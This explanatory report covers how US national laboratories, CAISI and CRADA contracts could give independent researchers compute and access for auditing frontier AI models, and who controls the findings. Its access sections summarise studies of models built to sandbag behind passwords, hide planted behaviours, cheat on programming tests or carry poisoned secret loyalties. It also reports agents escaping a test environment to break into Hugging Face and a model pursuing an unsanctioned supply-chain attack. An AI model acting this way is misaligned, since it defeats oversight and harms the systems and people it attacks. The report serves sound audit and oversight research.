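# Government Compute Partnerships for Independent Safety Research on Frontier AI Models

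## What is a government compute partnership, and why would safety research need one?

A government compute partnership is a contractual arrangement that lets outsiders use a government research institution's computers, and often its secure buildings and staff. Several kinds of contract can create one, because the term is not a legal category. Physicists, chemists and biologists have worked this way for decades. A partnership for AI safety research would join a company that has built a powerful AI model, a government laboratory with large computers, and independent researchers who want to find out whether the model is dangerous and publish the answer.

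### Models, and the people who test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers are the companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Building a model gives the developer mainly a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Most developers therefore keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control. Everyone else uses the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send text and get a reply, but they can't see how the model produced it.

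An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give the model a piece of software with a known flaw and count how often it breaks in. Safety research studies why models behave dangerously and how to prevent it, which often requires changing the model or looking inside it. An API is enough for many evaluations, but much safety research needs more. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which separate teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team with only the API did not. A single experiment with different people on each team can't establish how often that would happen, but it shows the kind of question that an API may not be enough to answer.

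The developer's own staff do most of the testing of a frontier model. They have the weights, the training records and the computers, but they also work for the company that earns money when the model goes on sale. A third-party evaluator is a person or organization that tests a model and is neither its developer nor under the developer's control. Demand for third-party evaluators is rising. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with these evaluators, but also reports doubts about how mature the science is and how independent the field is.

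The investigation of a 2026 breach gives some support to the second doubt. AI agents belonging to OpenAI had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved in the breach. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report.

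### The laboratories and CAISI

The United States has public institutions that own large computers and have long shared them. The most important are the Department of Energy (DOE) national laboratories, which grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. There are 17, and contractors manage 16 of them, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). The government owns the land, buildings and equipment and sets the mission, while the contractor employs the scientists and runs the laboratory. The wartime project adopted this arrangement because it helped recruit the best scientists, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. At Los Alamos, for example, the contractor is Triad National Security, which DOE's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists as a combination of Battelle Memorial Institute, the University of California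 and Texas A&M University. A company that wants to work with Los Alamos therefore deals with Triad, under rules that DOE sets.

Many laboratories have user facilities, which are research installations, such as supercomputers or X-ray sources, that outside researchers can apply to use. Applicants usually submit a proposal for other scientists to review. Most laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a legal status for organizations that a contractor runs for a sponsoring agency. This status limits the outside work they can do.

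The government's dedicated AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and in 2026 it took the name in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its latest agreements with developers use the older abbreviation, CAISI. The center is industry's main point of contact for testing, and it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. Developers take part voluntarily, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

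CAISI is a small operation, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has agreements with developers, but the computers are at the national laboratories.

### What an outside researcher lacks

A university group or nonprofit that wants to study a frontier model is short of access to the model, computing power, secure premises and, for some questions, classified knowledge. A government laboratory can supply all of these except access to the model.

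Only the developer can grant access to a model, unless the weights are already public. Besides permission to send questions, a serious study may need the weights, a version of the model without its safeguards, the training data, or the logs of an incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to an API; evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that outsiders typically have too little technical information and time, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

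Being a government body does not solve this problem. Britain's state-funded AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISI and has typically tested models before their release, but in September 2026 it reportedly had to do without new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to hold the models back from the British until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. If the report is right, the institute lost access because of the White House's request, and more computing power would not have restored it.

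The US government has more leverage over American developers, but it too mostly requests access rather than requiring it. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified process for deciding which models have advanced hacking abilities. Developers that choose to take part are then to make those models available to the government for up to 30 days before anyone else gets early access (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The scheme gives the models to government agencies, so independent researchers gain nothing from it directly.

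Researchers don't need a developer's agreement to obtain a model whose weights are published. CAISI obtained GLM-5.2 without an agreement with the Chinese company Z.ai because anyone could download the model, and a national laboratory could already run such a model for outside researchers. Access is harder to arrange when the developer keeps the weights secret.

Computing power is the most obvious thing a national laboratory can offer. In the November 2026 TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, DOE machines took second, third and fourth place: El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). A newer DOE machine, Lux, entered the list at number 14. It is the first of two that the chipmaker AMD is developing in a $1 billion deal with the department, according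 to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. The deal's value is 100 times CAISI's annual allocation.

The ranking somewhat overstates the government's capacity for AI work. It measures how fast a machine solves large systems of linear equations at high numerical precision, whereas AI models mostly run at lower precision, and the government's machines are also used for much other work. Private companies also own far more AI hardware. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), in the Russian trade publication Открытые системы, cites an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that five American cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A national laboratory can still offer a lot to a university group that wants to study a model someone else has built, even though it cannot match the developers at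 building models.

Extra computing power can make up for some missing access. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, how many queries they could make and how much of the model's internals they could see. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, but that access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one. Both tests used small classifiers built for the purpose, so they provide little evidence of how much computing power would be needed to make up for missing access to a frontier model. They do suggest that a laboratory with computers but no access to a model's weights could still help with some audits.

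Secure premises matter because anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards. Few universities could promise a developer that this will not happen. National laboratories have guarded sites, isolated networks and staff with security clearances because they already keep nuclear secrets. A secure site does not remove the developer's worry that researchers might remember proprietary information and leak it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* treats such leaks as unlikely but possible.

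Classified knowledge is a narrower need, which the government can meet but neither independent researchers nor the developer can. To judge whether a model gives real help with designing a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which answers are correct, and in the United States much of that information is secret. People with the right clearances can write and grade the test, but they may be unable to publish the questions or the score.

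### The forms of contract

An outside party can work with the government under several kinds of agreement, and five of them come up repeatedly:

- A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party pool resources for joint research, with no federal money going to the outside party.
- A user facility agreement admits outside researchers to a government installation, normally free if the results are open to publication and at full cost if the user keeps them private.
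- Under a strategic partnership project, which older documents call "work for others", a customer pays the laboratory to carry out a defined task that draws on its special equipment or expertise.
- Under a procurement contract the money flows the other way, and the government buys goods or services from a company.
- A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do together and ordinarily commits neither side to spend money.

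Each form of agreement has its own default for who may see the results. According to *Guide to Partnering with DOE's National Laboratories* (Furey, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2016), the laboratory can protect data from a CRADA from public release for up to five years, and the customer of a strategic partnership project can often keep the data private indefinitely. Under the non-proprietary user agreement, by contrast, the research data become public, as the Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories* states. The parties cannot choose freely among these forms. Berkeley Lab, one of the DOE laboratories, requires a CRADA partner to collaborate in the research and not merely pay for it.

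### Secrecy, findings and good relations

The developer wants secrecy, the public wants findings, and the laboratory wants to stay on good terms with both.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies were worried about trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern. But the facts a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, can be the same facts an evaluator needs to explain a risk. Another of Reuters' sources said that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

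A government host's neutrality depends partly on how it is funded. The Federation of American Scientists argues that FFRDCs sponsored by the Department of Defense do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, because their agreements restrict outside work. This argument applies only partly to DOE laboratories. Most of these must recover their full costs, and in a CRADA the partner often pays for the laboratory's share of the work, as Furey and colleagues note. A laboratory that hopes for more funding from a developer, or access to its next model, has a reason to soften its assessment of the current one.

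Governments also have secrets and preferences, so moving a test from a developer to a government may only change who decides what the public hears. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article at ABC News, and two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. However, NIST still lists new draft guidance from the center and an item on a Chinese model released in August 2026.

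A government laboratory can therefore provide computers, secure buildings and cleared experts, but the developer has to supply the model, and the contract has to guarantee the freedom to publish. It is unclear whether any agreement can protect secrets well enough that a developer will share its most capable model, while still letting researchers disclose enough about their results to give outsiders good reason to believe them.

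## What access and how much computing does independent safety research need?

The access and computing power a researcher needs depend on the question. Asking a model for dangerous instructions may be enough to find out whether it gives them out. Checking whether the model hid an ability during the test probably requires retraining it, which takes far more computing power and far more trust from the developer.

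The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published in January 2024. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed that outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send inputs and read outputs, known as black-box access. A model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so an auditor with only this access can find failures but can't rule out others. They wanted auditors to also have white-box access, the freedom to inspect and change everything inside the model, and "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data and internal test results. The paper surveyed existing techniques, many developed on image classifiers. It did not compare auditors who had different access to the same model, but later experiments have done so.

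The terms for levels of access are not yet standardised, and "grey-box" means different things to different people. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that everyone adopt the same three terms: black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts fine-tuning (further training on examples the researcher chooses) as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but not the weights. Because a contract that promised "grey-box access" would leave the actual access mostly undefined, it is better to look at what each level lets a researcher do.

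### The levels of access

**Querying a model through an interface** is the access any paying customer has, and often all that a third-party evaluator gets. It shows what the product does as sold, and how often. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because an AI system is easy to query repeatedly and its answers are evidence about the real system. But a refusal can look much like an inability, so researchers can't tell what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. Limits on the number of queries can also leave too few results for sound statistics, and if the developer replaces the model, nobody else can repeat the test.

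**Queries with safeguards removed.** A developer can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. Evaluators can then estimate how dangerous the model would be without protection, and switch the filters back on to see how much they reduce the danger. *Expanding External Access* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both given CAISI and its British counterpart several versions of their safeguards to test. This level of access doesn't reveal whether a model is sandbagging (concealing what it can do), because a sandbagging model gives wrong answers instead of refusing.

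**Output probabilities and reasoning text.** A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then picks one. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.1% would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single query. Developers worry that these probabilities can also reveal the model's size and design.

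Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can show that a model withheld an answer it knew, or that it suspected a test. Apollo Research (2026), a third-party evaluator, warns that a model may recognize a test without writing this down, and argues that evaluators therefore need white-box access. A less demanding remedy is to make the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use, although it still lists awareness of being tested among its limitations.

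**Fine-tuning.** The best evidence on sandbagging comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two scored badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours with prompts, transcripts and some tools for reading the models' internals, it classified one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, still worse than guessing.

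Training on a single correct worked example, however, restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. It is more useful for measuring the most a model can do, because the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the model was hiding anything. But the example had to come from the same test, so the evaluator must already know which ability to look for. Models with a password may also be easier to unlock than models that conceal an ability for reasons of their own. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that changing a model's weights or internal signals gave more conservative estimates of risk than prompts alone.

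**Reading and editing internal activations.** Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. Testing it with prompts can only show whether it pandered in the cases tried. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way.

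In practice these tools have been less impressive. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and was further trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making ten guesses at the behavior each time. With ordinary chat it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best, at 58.0%, with a black-box tool in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or edited activations helped somewhat on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat on the models with the strongest training against confession.

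This result partly reflects the investigator agent, a small model from 2025. In one case a tool's output pointed to programming tests, where the target cheated, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The winning black-box tool also requires researchers to send text without the usual division into user and assistant, which a chat window doesn't allow. Developers could probably make evaluators much more effective by allowing this, at little risk to their secrets.

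Of the techniques Casper and colleagues list, only copying the weights strictly requires unrestricted access to them. Researchers could do everything else through an interface that runs any analysis on request while the weights stay where they are, although building one that is both flexible and secure is an unsolved problem. A copy still has advantages. It never changes, so others can repeat the work years later, and the developer can't withdraw it. *Expanding External Access* reports that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. A government site that held a copy would need to be able to keep it secure.

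**Training data and documentation.** Training data can reveal behavior that questioning the model misses. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when this would benefit one politician. The models did so in about 70% of the intended situations and behaved normally otherwise. Five prompting techniques detected nothing unless the auditor knew who the politician was, and even then no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time.

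Lamerton and Roger then had an AI monitor rate how suspicious 100 random samples of the training data looked. When one-eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the worst rating came from the poisoned part. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three samples with the worst rating did. These counts are small, but one suspicious sample is enough to start an investigation. An attacker could disguise the data better, and the study did not test white-box tools, which might also have worked.

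The developer's own code can save an auditor weeks of setup, and after an incident the logs show which tools an agent used and in what order. Neither can show how the model will behave in situations nobody has recorded.

On the whole, the newer experiments support Casper and colleagues' case for access to fine-tuning and training data more than their case for access to activations. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective and the one with only an API failed. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. All of these experiments used behaviors that researchers had planted in models much smaller than today's largest, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to a frontier model.

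### The computing: a worked example

The French developer Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral says the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The table uses a rounded figure of one trillion and shows how many accelerators (the specialized chips that run AI models) each job would fill, if each accelerator has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The 4-bit and 8-bit figures come from Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on your own machines.

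| Job | Memory, in terabytes (TB) | Accelerators of 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model at 4 bits per parameter | 0.63 | 8 |
| Run it at 8 bits | 1.2 | 15 |
| Run it at 16 bits (2 bytes) | 2 | 25 |
| Fine-tune a small adapter | about 2.3 | 29 |
| Fine-tune every parameter | 16 | 200 |

Full fine-tuning needs so much memory because the machine has to store more than the weights. For each parameter, a common set-up stores the weight itself (2 bytes), the direction in which to adjust it (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages that steady the adjustments (8 bytes). The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB for a model with a trillion parameters. Processing the training texts takes further memory.

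Most safety experiments can avoid this expense by training an adapter, a small set of extra numbers, while the original weights stay fixed. For a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million numbers, an adapter of the kind Sheshadri and colleagues used adds two strips of 8,192 by 64, or about one million numbers (1.6% of the original). At that proportion, a trillion-parameter model needs only about 0.26 TB more memory to train than to run. Lamerton and Roger also used adapters. Researchers need the 200 accelerators only for questions that they can't answer with an adapter, such as what happens when training changes the whole model.

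Running the model at lower precision is cheaper still, but it changes the model being studied. Unsloth says its 223 GB compressed version, which is small enough for a powerful desktop computer, retains 91% of the original's top-1 accuracy. That may be good enough for writing code, but a researcher who found a rare dangerous behavior in this version, or failed to find one, would have to check the result on the original.

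Evaluations of agents use a lot of computing because they take so long. Mistral published a chart of coding agents whose scale for average tokens per task runs up to 20 million. Suppose an evaluator sets 100 tasks, tries each ten times, and needs eight hours per attempt. If the 25 accelerators can handle 20 attempts at once, the work takes 400 hours, or 10,000 accelerator-hours. A full day of fine-tuning on 200 accelerators takes 4,800. On these assumptions, the evaluation needs one-eighth as many chips as the fine-tuning but uses about twice as much machine time. It would also need extra memory to keep track of the 20 simultaneous attempts.

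An audit needs much more computing when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Lamerton and Roger note that an auditor could test every plausible beneficiary of a secret loyalty against every plausible trigger, with about 20 conversations for each pair. With 100 beneficiaries and 100 triggers, that would take 200,000 conversations. They consider even a moderately broad search of this kind impractical because of the computing it would require.

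Repeating a model's original training takes far more computing. Large 4 took roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). That comes to nearly six million chip-hours, hundreds of times what the agent evaluation above used. Hardly any outside group could study how a behavior first arises during the training of a full-size model. A public supercomputer would help most with full fine-tuning and long evaluations, if its operators grant the time.

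### What open-weight models can stand in for

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, already support much of this research. Taylor, Sheshadri, Lamerton and their colleagues all built their test models from them, which let them plant a behavior and know for certain it was there. A closed model without a known flaw would have been less useful for this. Open-weight models are also the right subject for questions about those models themselves, such as whether a stranger could strip the safeguards from Large 4.

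Models that researchers can download are a poor substitute for closed ones when measuring how capable the best models are. Mistral published blind comparisons of code in which graders preferred the closed Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 in 78% of cases. Coding is only one skill, but a dangerous ability that appears first in the strongest models may not exist yet in the downloadable ones.

Researchers also cannot use an open model to explain what a particular closed model did. In October 2026, UK AISI published an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software or suppliers that the victim relies on. A researcher with Large 4 could build a similar situation and see whether that model did something similar, but would learn little about Mythos 5, which was trained differently. For the same reason, researchers cannot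 use open models to answer questions about a developer's own filters, training data and logs. They also need access to the closed model to check whether methods developed on open models work at the frontier.

### What outside evaluators say they lack

Apollo Research wants white-box access soon, arguing that without it, governments and outside evaluators may become unable to check claims that a model will stay under human control. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in getting this access. The mixed results of white-box tools in *AuditBench* suggest that access alone won't be enough, but evaluators can't improve these tools for frontier models without trying them on those models.

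Time is just as scarce. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access* reports that Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run tests they already have, but can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Evaluators with deeper access need more time, because fine-tuning a model or studying its activations takes longer than prompting it.

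Evaluators also have to take a good deal on trust. OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but an assurance is much less informative than the results themselves. All three of these organizations already had early access to models. A university group without a developer's agreement would first have to get that access and then find 25 accelerators.

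## What does a CRADA allow, and who controls the results?

A CRADA could give such a group the 25 accelerators free of charge and bring in the developer as another partner. It could also keep the group's findings secret for years. Both depend partly on section 3710a of title 15 of the United States Code and partly on the contract. Congress wrote the statute to turn government discoveries into products, so it covers patents at length and findings only briefly.

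### Where the CRADA came from

The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980 required federal laboratories to transfer their technology to companies and to state and local governments, but few laboratories did much to comply. Congress therefore created the CRADA in 1986, according to *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998). At first, only government-run laboratories could sign one, which excluded nearly all of DOE's.

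Critics complained to Congress that DOE headquarters took up to two years to decide whether a laboratory could enter an agreement on patents, licenses or joint work, and that it invoked national security for plainly civilian technology. In a 1989 act, Congress extended CRADAs to contractor-operated laboratories and added the secrecy rules that matter most to safety research. DOE needed more than a year to write its implementing rules and amend its contracts. But Schacht and McLoughlin put the total at about 3,000 CRADAs by January 1998, including one on chip lithography with a group led by Intel.

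### What the statute lets a laboratory do

Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a(d)(1), one or more federal laboratories can sign a CRADA with one or more non-federal parties. The agreement must be for "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission. The laboratory can provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, with or without payment. The partner can provide all of these, as well as money.

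Universities and other nonprofits are eligible partners, so a laboratory, a developer and an independent evaluator could all sign the same agreement. The laboratory could give the evaluator supercomputer time at no charge, but it couldn't pay the evaluator's wages because of the ban on funding partners. A grant from another federal program might cover them, since DOE's August order on CRADAs (DOE, 2026) lets partners contribute federal money they already have if the terms of the original award allow it.

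A contractor-operated laboratory can't sign a CRADA until its agency approves it. The laboratory must send the agency the proposed agreement with a statement of the work's purpose and scope. The agency has 30 days to approve it, request changes or reject it, and must explain any changes or rejection in writing. If the agency misses the deadline, the laboratory still can't sign. At a government-operated laboratory such as NIST, the agency may reserve a 30-day period in which to object.

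The August order replaced DOE (2016), which was last revised in October 2024. Under the new order, contractors can approve low-risk agreements themselves if the work falls within a scope that the department has already approved. Classified work can now take this route with special permission, whereas the old order excluded it. The first evaluation of a frontier model would probably still need a full review, since it would be unlikely to fit a scope written for other work.

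**Inventions.** When a laboratory employee invents something under a CRADA, the laboratory must offer the partner an option on an exclusive license for a field of use they agreed on in advance. The partner keeps title to anything its own employees invent alone. The government normally gets a paid-up license to all of these inventions, so it can use them, or have others use them on its behalf, without paying.

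The option to take an exclusive license suits a company that wants to turn a laboratory's discovery into a product. But in a safety partnership, if a laboratory scientist patents a better way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities, the developer whose model was being tested could take an exclusive license and stop other evaluators from using the method, except when they work for the government. The parties can avoid this by defining the license's field narrowly, for instance as the developer's own internal testing. DOE also recognizes that some partners won't want the option at all. The problem may seldom arise, because most evaluations produce data and software rather than patentable inventions.

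The government can override a partner's exclusive license in exceptional circumstances, for example when the partner isn't reasonably meeting a health or safety need. It can require the partner to license someone else, or grant the license itself, but the partner can appeal and go to court.

This licensing power is the only part of the statute under which a danger to health or safety overrides a partner's rights, and it covers only inventions. A finding that a model outputs instructions for making a nerve agent is data, so the government couldn't use this power to publish the finding or make the developer publish it.

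Agencies must review their conduct rules to make sure they cover the conflicts of interest that CRADAs are likely to create. The 1989 act is stricter about contractor-operated laboratories. Employees there may not have a substantial role in preparing, negotiating or approving a CRADA if they know that they or a close relative have a financial interest in the partner. The same applies if they are discussing a job with someone who has such an interest. An agency official can make an exception if the interest is too small to matter.

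These restrictions apply to the people who make the agreement, not to a scientist who only runs the experiments, even if that scientist hopes to work for the developer. Other conduct rules might cover the scientist. The restrictions also don't address the laboratory's own interest in keeping a generous partner.

**American manufacturing.** Laboratory directors must give preference to businesses in the United States that agree to make the resulting products substantially there. If a foreign company or government controls the partner, the director must also consider whether the foreign country involved lets American organizations enter similar agreements. For a French developer such as Mistral, the director would have to consider whether France does.

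DOE's model agreement extends the manufacturing promise from inventions to all intellectual property from the work. It is unclear how this applies to an AI model, which a company may train in one country and run in several others. A partner that can't make the promise can offer DOE some other benefit to the American economy.

### The two secrecy rules

Subsection (c)(7) treats information from the partner differently from information the research produces. Paragraph (A) forbids disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from the partner during the work. The prohibition has no time limit and no exception for public safety.

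Under paragraph (B), the laboratory director, or the agency if a contractor operates the laboratory, "may provide appropriate protections" against the release of results for up to five years. These protections include exempting the results from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. They cover only results that would count as confidential business information if a company had supplied them.

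| Information | Rule | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential business information obtained from the partner | The laboratory may not disclose it | None |
| Results that would be confidential if a company had supplied them | The director or agency may withhold them | 5 years, or up to 30 with a special finding |
| All other results | The CRADA statute gives no ground for withholding them | Not applicable |

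Congress added the 30-year protection period in 2021. To grant it, the agency must find that the information could reasonably need protection for that long to be commercialized. The statute gives nuclear technology as an example. Under DOE's new order, the laboratory and its partner apply for it in writing and can cite the technology's maturity, its development timeline or its implications for national security.

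A reactor design might take decades to reach the market, but nobody plans to sell a finding that a model is dangerous, so a 30-year hold on that finding would be hard to justify. A company might still obtain such a hold for a new safeguard developed in the same project. For most findings, the five-year period is the greater concern. Developers often replace their models within months, so a report published after five years may describe a model that nobody uses anymore.

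### Who owns a dangerous finding?

Suppose a developer lends an unreleased model to a national laboratory under a CRADA. The laboratory's biologists discover that the model can guide beginners through a step where they usually fail when making a pathogen. The developer didn't know this. The biologists want to publish, and the developer objects.

The developer can argue that the finding falls under paragraph (A). The laboratory had the model only because the developer supplied it, and every answer came from the developer's property. Paragraph (A) covers information obtained "in the conduct of research", which seems to include more than the documents a partner hands over at the start. Developers also keep the behavior of unreleased models confidential, and competitors would like to know about it. If this argument is right, the laboratory may never disclose the finding without the developer's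 permission.

The biologists can reply that they couldn't have obtained the finding from the developer, because the developer didn't have it. They produced it by designing the trials, running them and grading the answers. The wording of paragraph (B) supports them, because its test is whether a result would be confidential "if the information had been obtained from a non-Federal party". That test makes sense only if results don't already count as information obtained from the partner.

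The biologists have the better argument about the finding itself, but the developer has a stronger claim to some of the details. For example, the report might explain that the model gives this help because a filter checks only the first paragraph of each answer. The success rate is a result of the research, but the description of the filter may be a trade secret, particularly if the developer supplied it. Most useful reports will contain both kinds of information, and the hardest disputes will probably be over explanations of why a model failed.

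Even if the finding counts as a result, the public has no immediate right to see it. Paragraph (B) lets an official decide whether to keep it secret, and the statute doesn't require that official to weigh the danger to the public. The request would come from a developer whose next model the laboratory hopes to test. The biologists could argue that a public hazard isn't commercial information, in which case the CRADA statute would give no ground for withholding it. The developer would answer that a fact that could drive away customers is plainly commercial.

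The statute leaves too much open for either side to rely on it, so before testing begins, the contract has to establish whether findings count as results and whether anyone may keep them secret.

A developer that isn't a party to the CRADA would have no claim under paragraph (A), which protects only the secrets of a partner "participating" in the agreement. An independent evaluator could sign a CRADA with the laboratory and study a published model, or query a closed one through an API. The developer could still enforce its own contract with the evaluator. This arrangement gives researchers more freedom to publish, but it won't get them the weights of a closed model.

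### What the standard contracts do with results

DOE's model agreement, which came with the 2016 order, settles most of this in the biologists' favor. "Proprietary Information" means information a party developed at private expense outside the CRADA and marked as proprietary. Whatever the work produces is "Generated Information", which would include the pathogen finding. It becomes "Protected CRADA Information" only if it meets the test in paragraph (B) and someone marks it. The parties have no duty to keep unmarked results secret.

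Each party can mark results as protected if its own employees produced them, but it needs the other party's agreement if the other's employees did. Control therefore depends on who runs the test. The developer needs the laboratory's consent to mark results from trials run by the laboratory's biologists, but not from the same trials run by its own engineers, even on the laboratory's computers. DOE's guidance also requires the parties to decide whether to mark information at the time it is produced, so neither should wait to see how unfavorable the conclusions are.

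Before publishing, each party must let the other review the text. The other party has 30 days to object in writing, and the publishing party only has to consider the objections. A developer could delay a paper by a month under this clause but couldn't veto one that contained no marked information.

Laboratories can replace these terms with alternatives that DOE has already approved, some of which are much better for the developer. Under one, any result that "discloses or duplicates" proprietary information is itself proprietary, so the five-year limit doesn't apply to it. A transcript in which the model reveals its hidden instructions would clearly qualify. A developer might argue that any explanation of a failed safeguard also qualifies.

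Another alternative has a longer publication review and begins with an acknowledgment that "an objective of this CRADA is to provide business advantages to the Participant". The party that wants to publish may not unreasonably refuse the other's suggestions. However, objections are valid only if they concern proprietary or protected information, export controls or patents, so a party can't object because the results are embarrassing.

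The most useful alternative for independent research is a DOE-approved clause under which the laboratory doesn't intend to mark any of its own results as protected. DOE approved it because some universities that run its laboratories have many foreign staff and students, and they avoid export restrictions by doing only "fundamental research", which anyone may publish. The clause can also be adapted for laboratories that are FFRDCs.

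The partner can still mark what its own employees produce, and must agree not to hand over export-controlled secrets. If a model's weights were under export control, the developer couldn't provide them on these terms. Even so, a safety partnership could use an existing clause to ask for publication without restrictions.

DOE (2016) warns users that most changes to its short agreement for small projects need approval and will probably delay the start. The 2026 order moved the standard agreements from the order itself to a guide that DOE can update separately. New agreements may therefore come to differ from the 2016 model, although existing ones keep their terms. DOE has to add the new order to each laboratory's operating contract, as it did on August 18 for the physics laboratory Fermilab, according to Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*.

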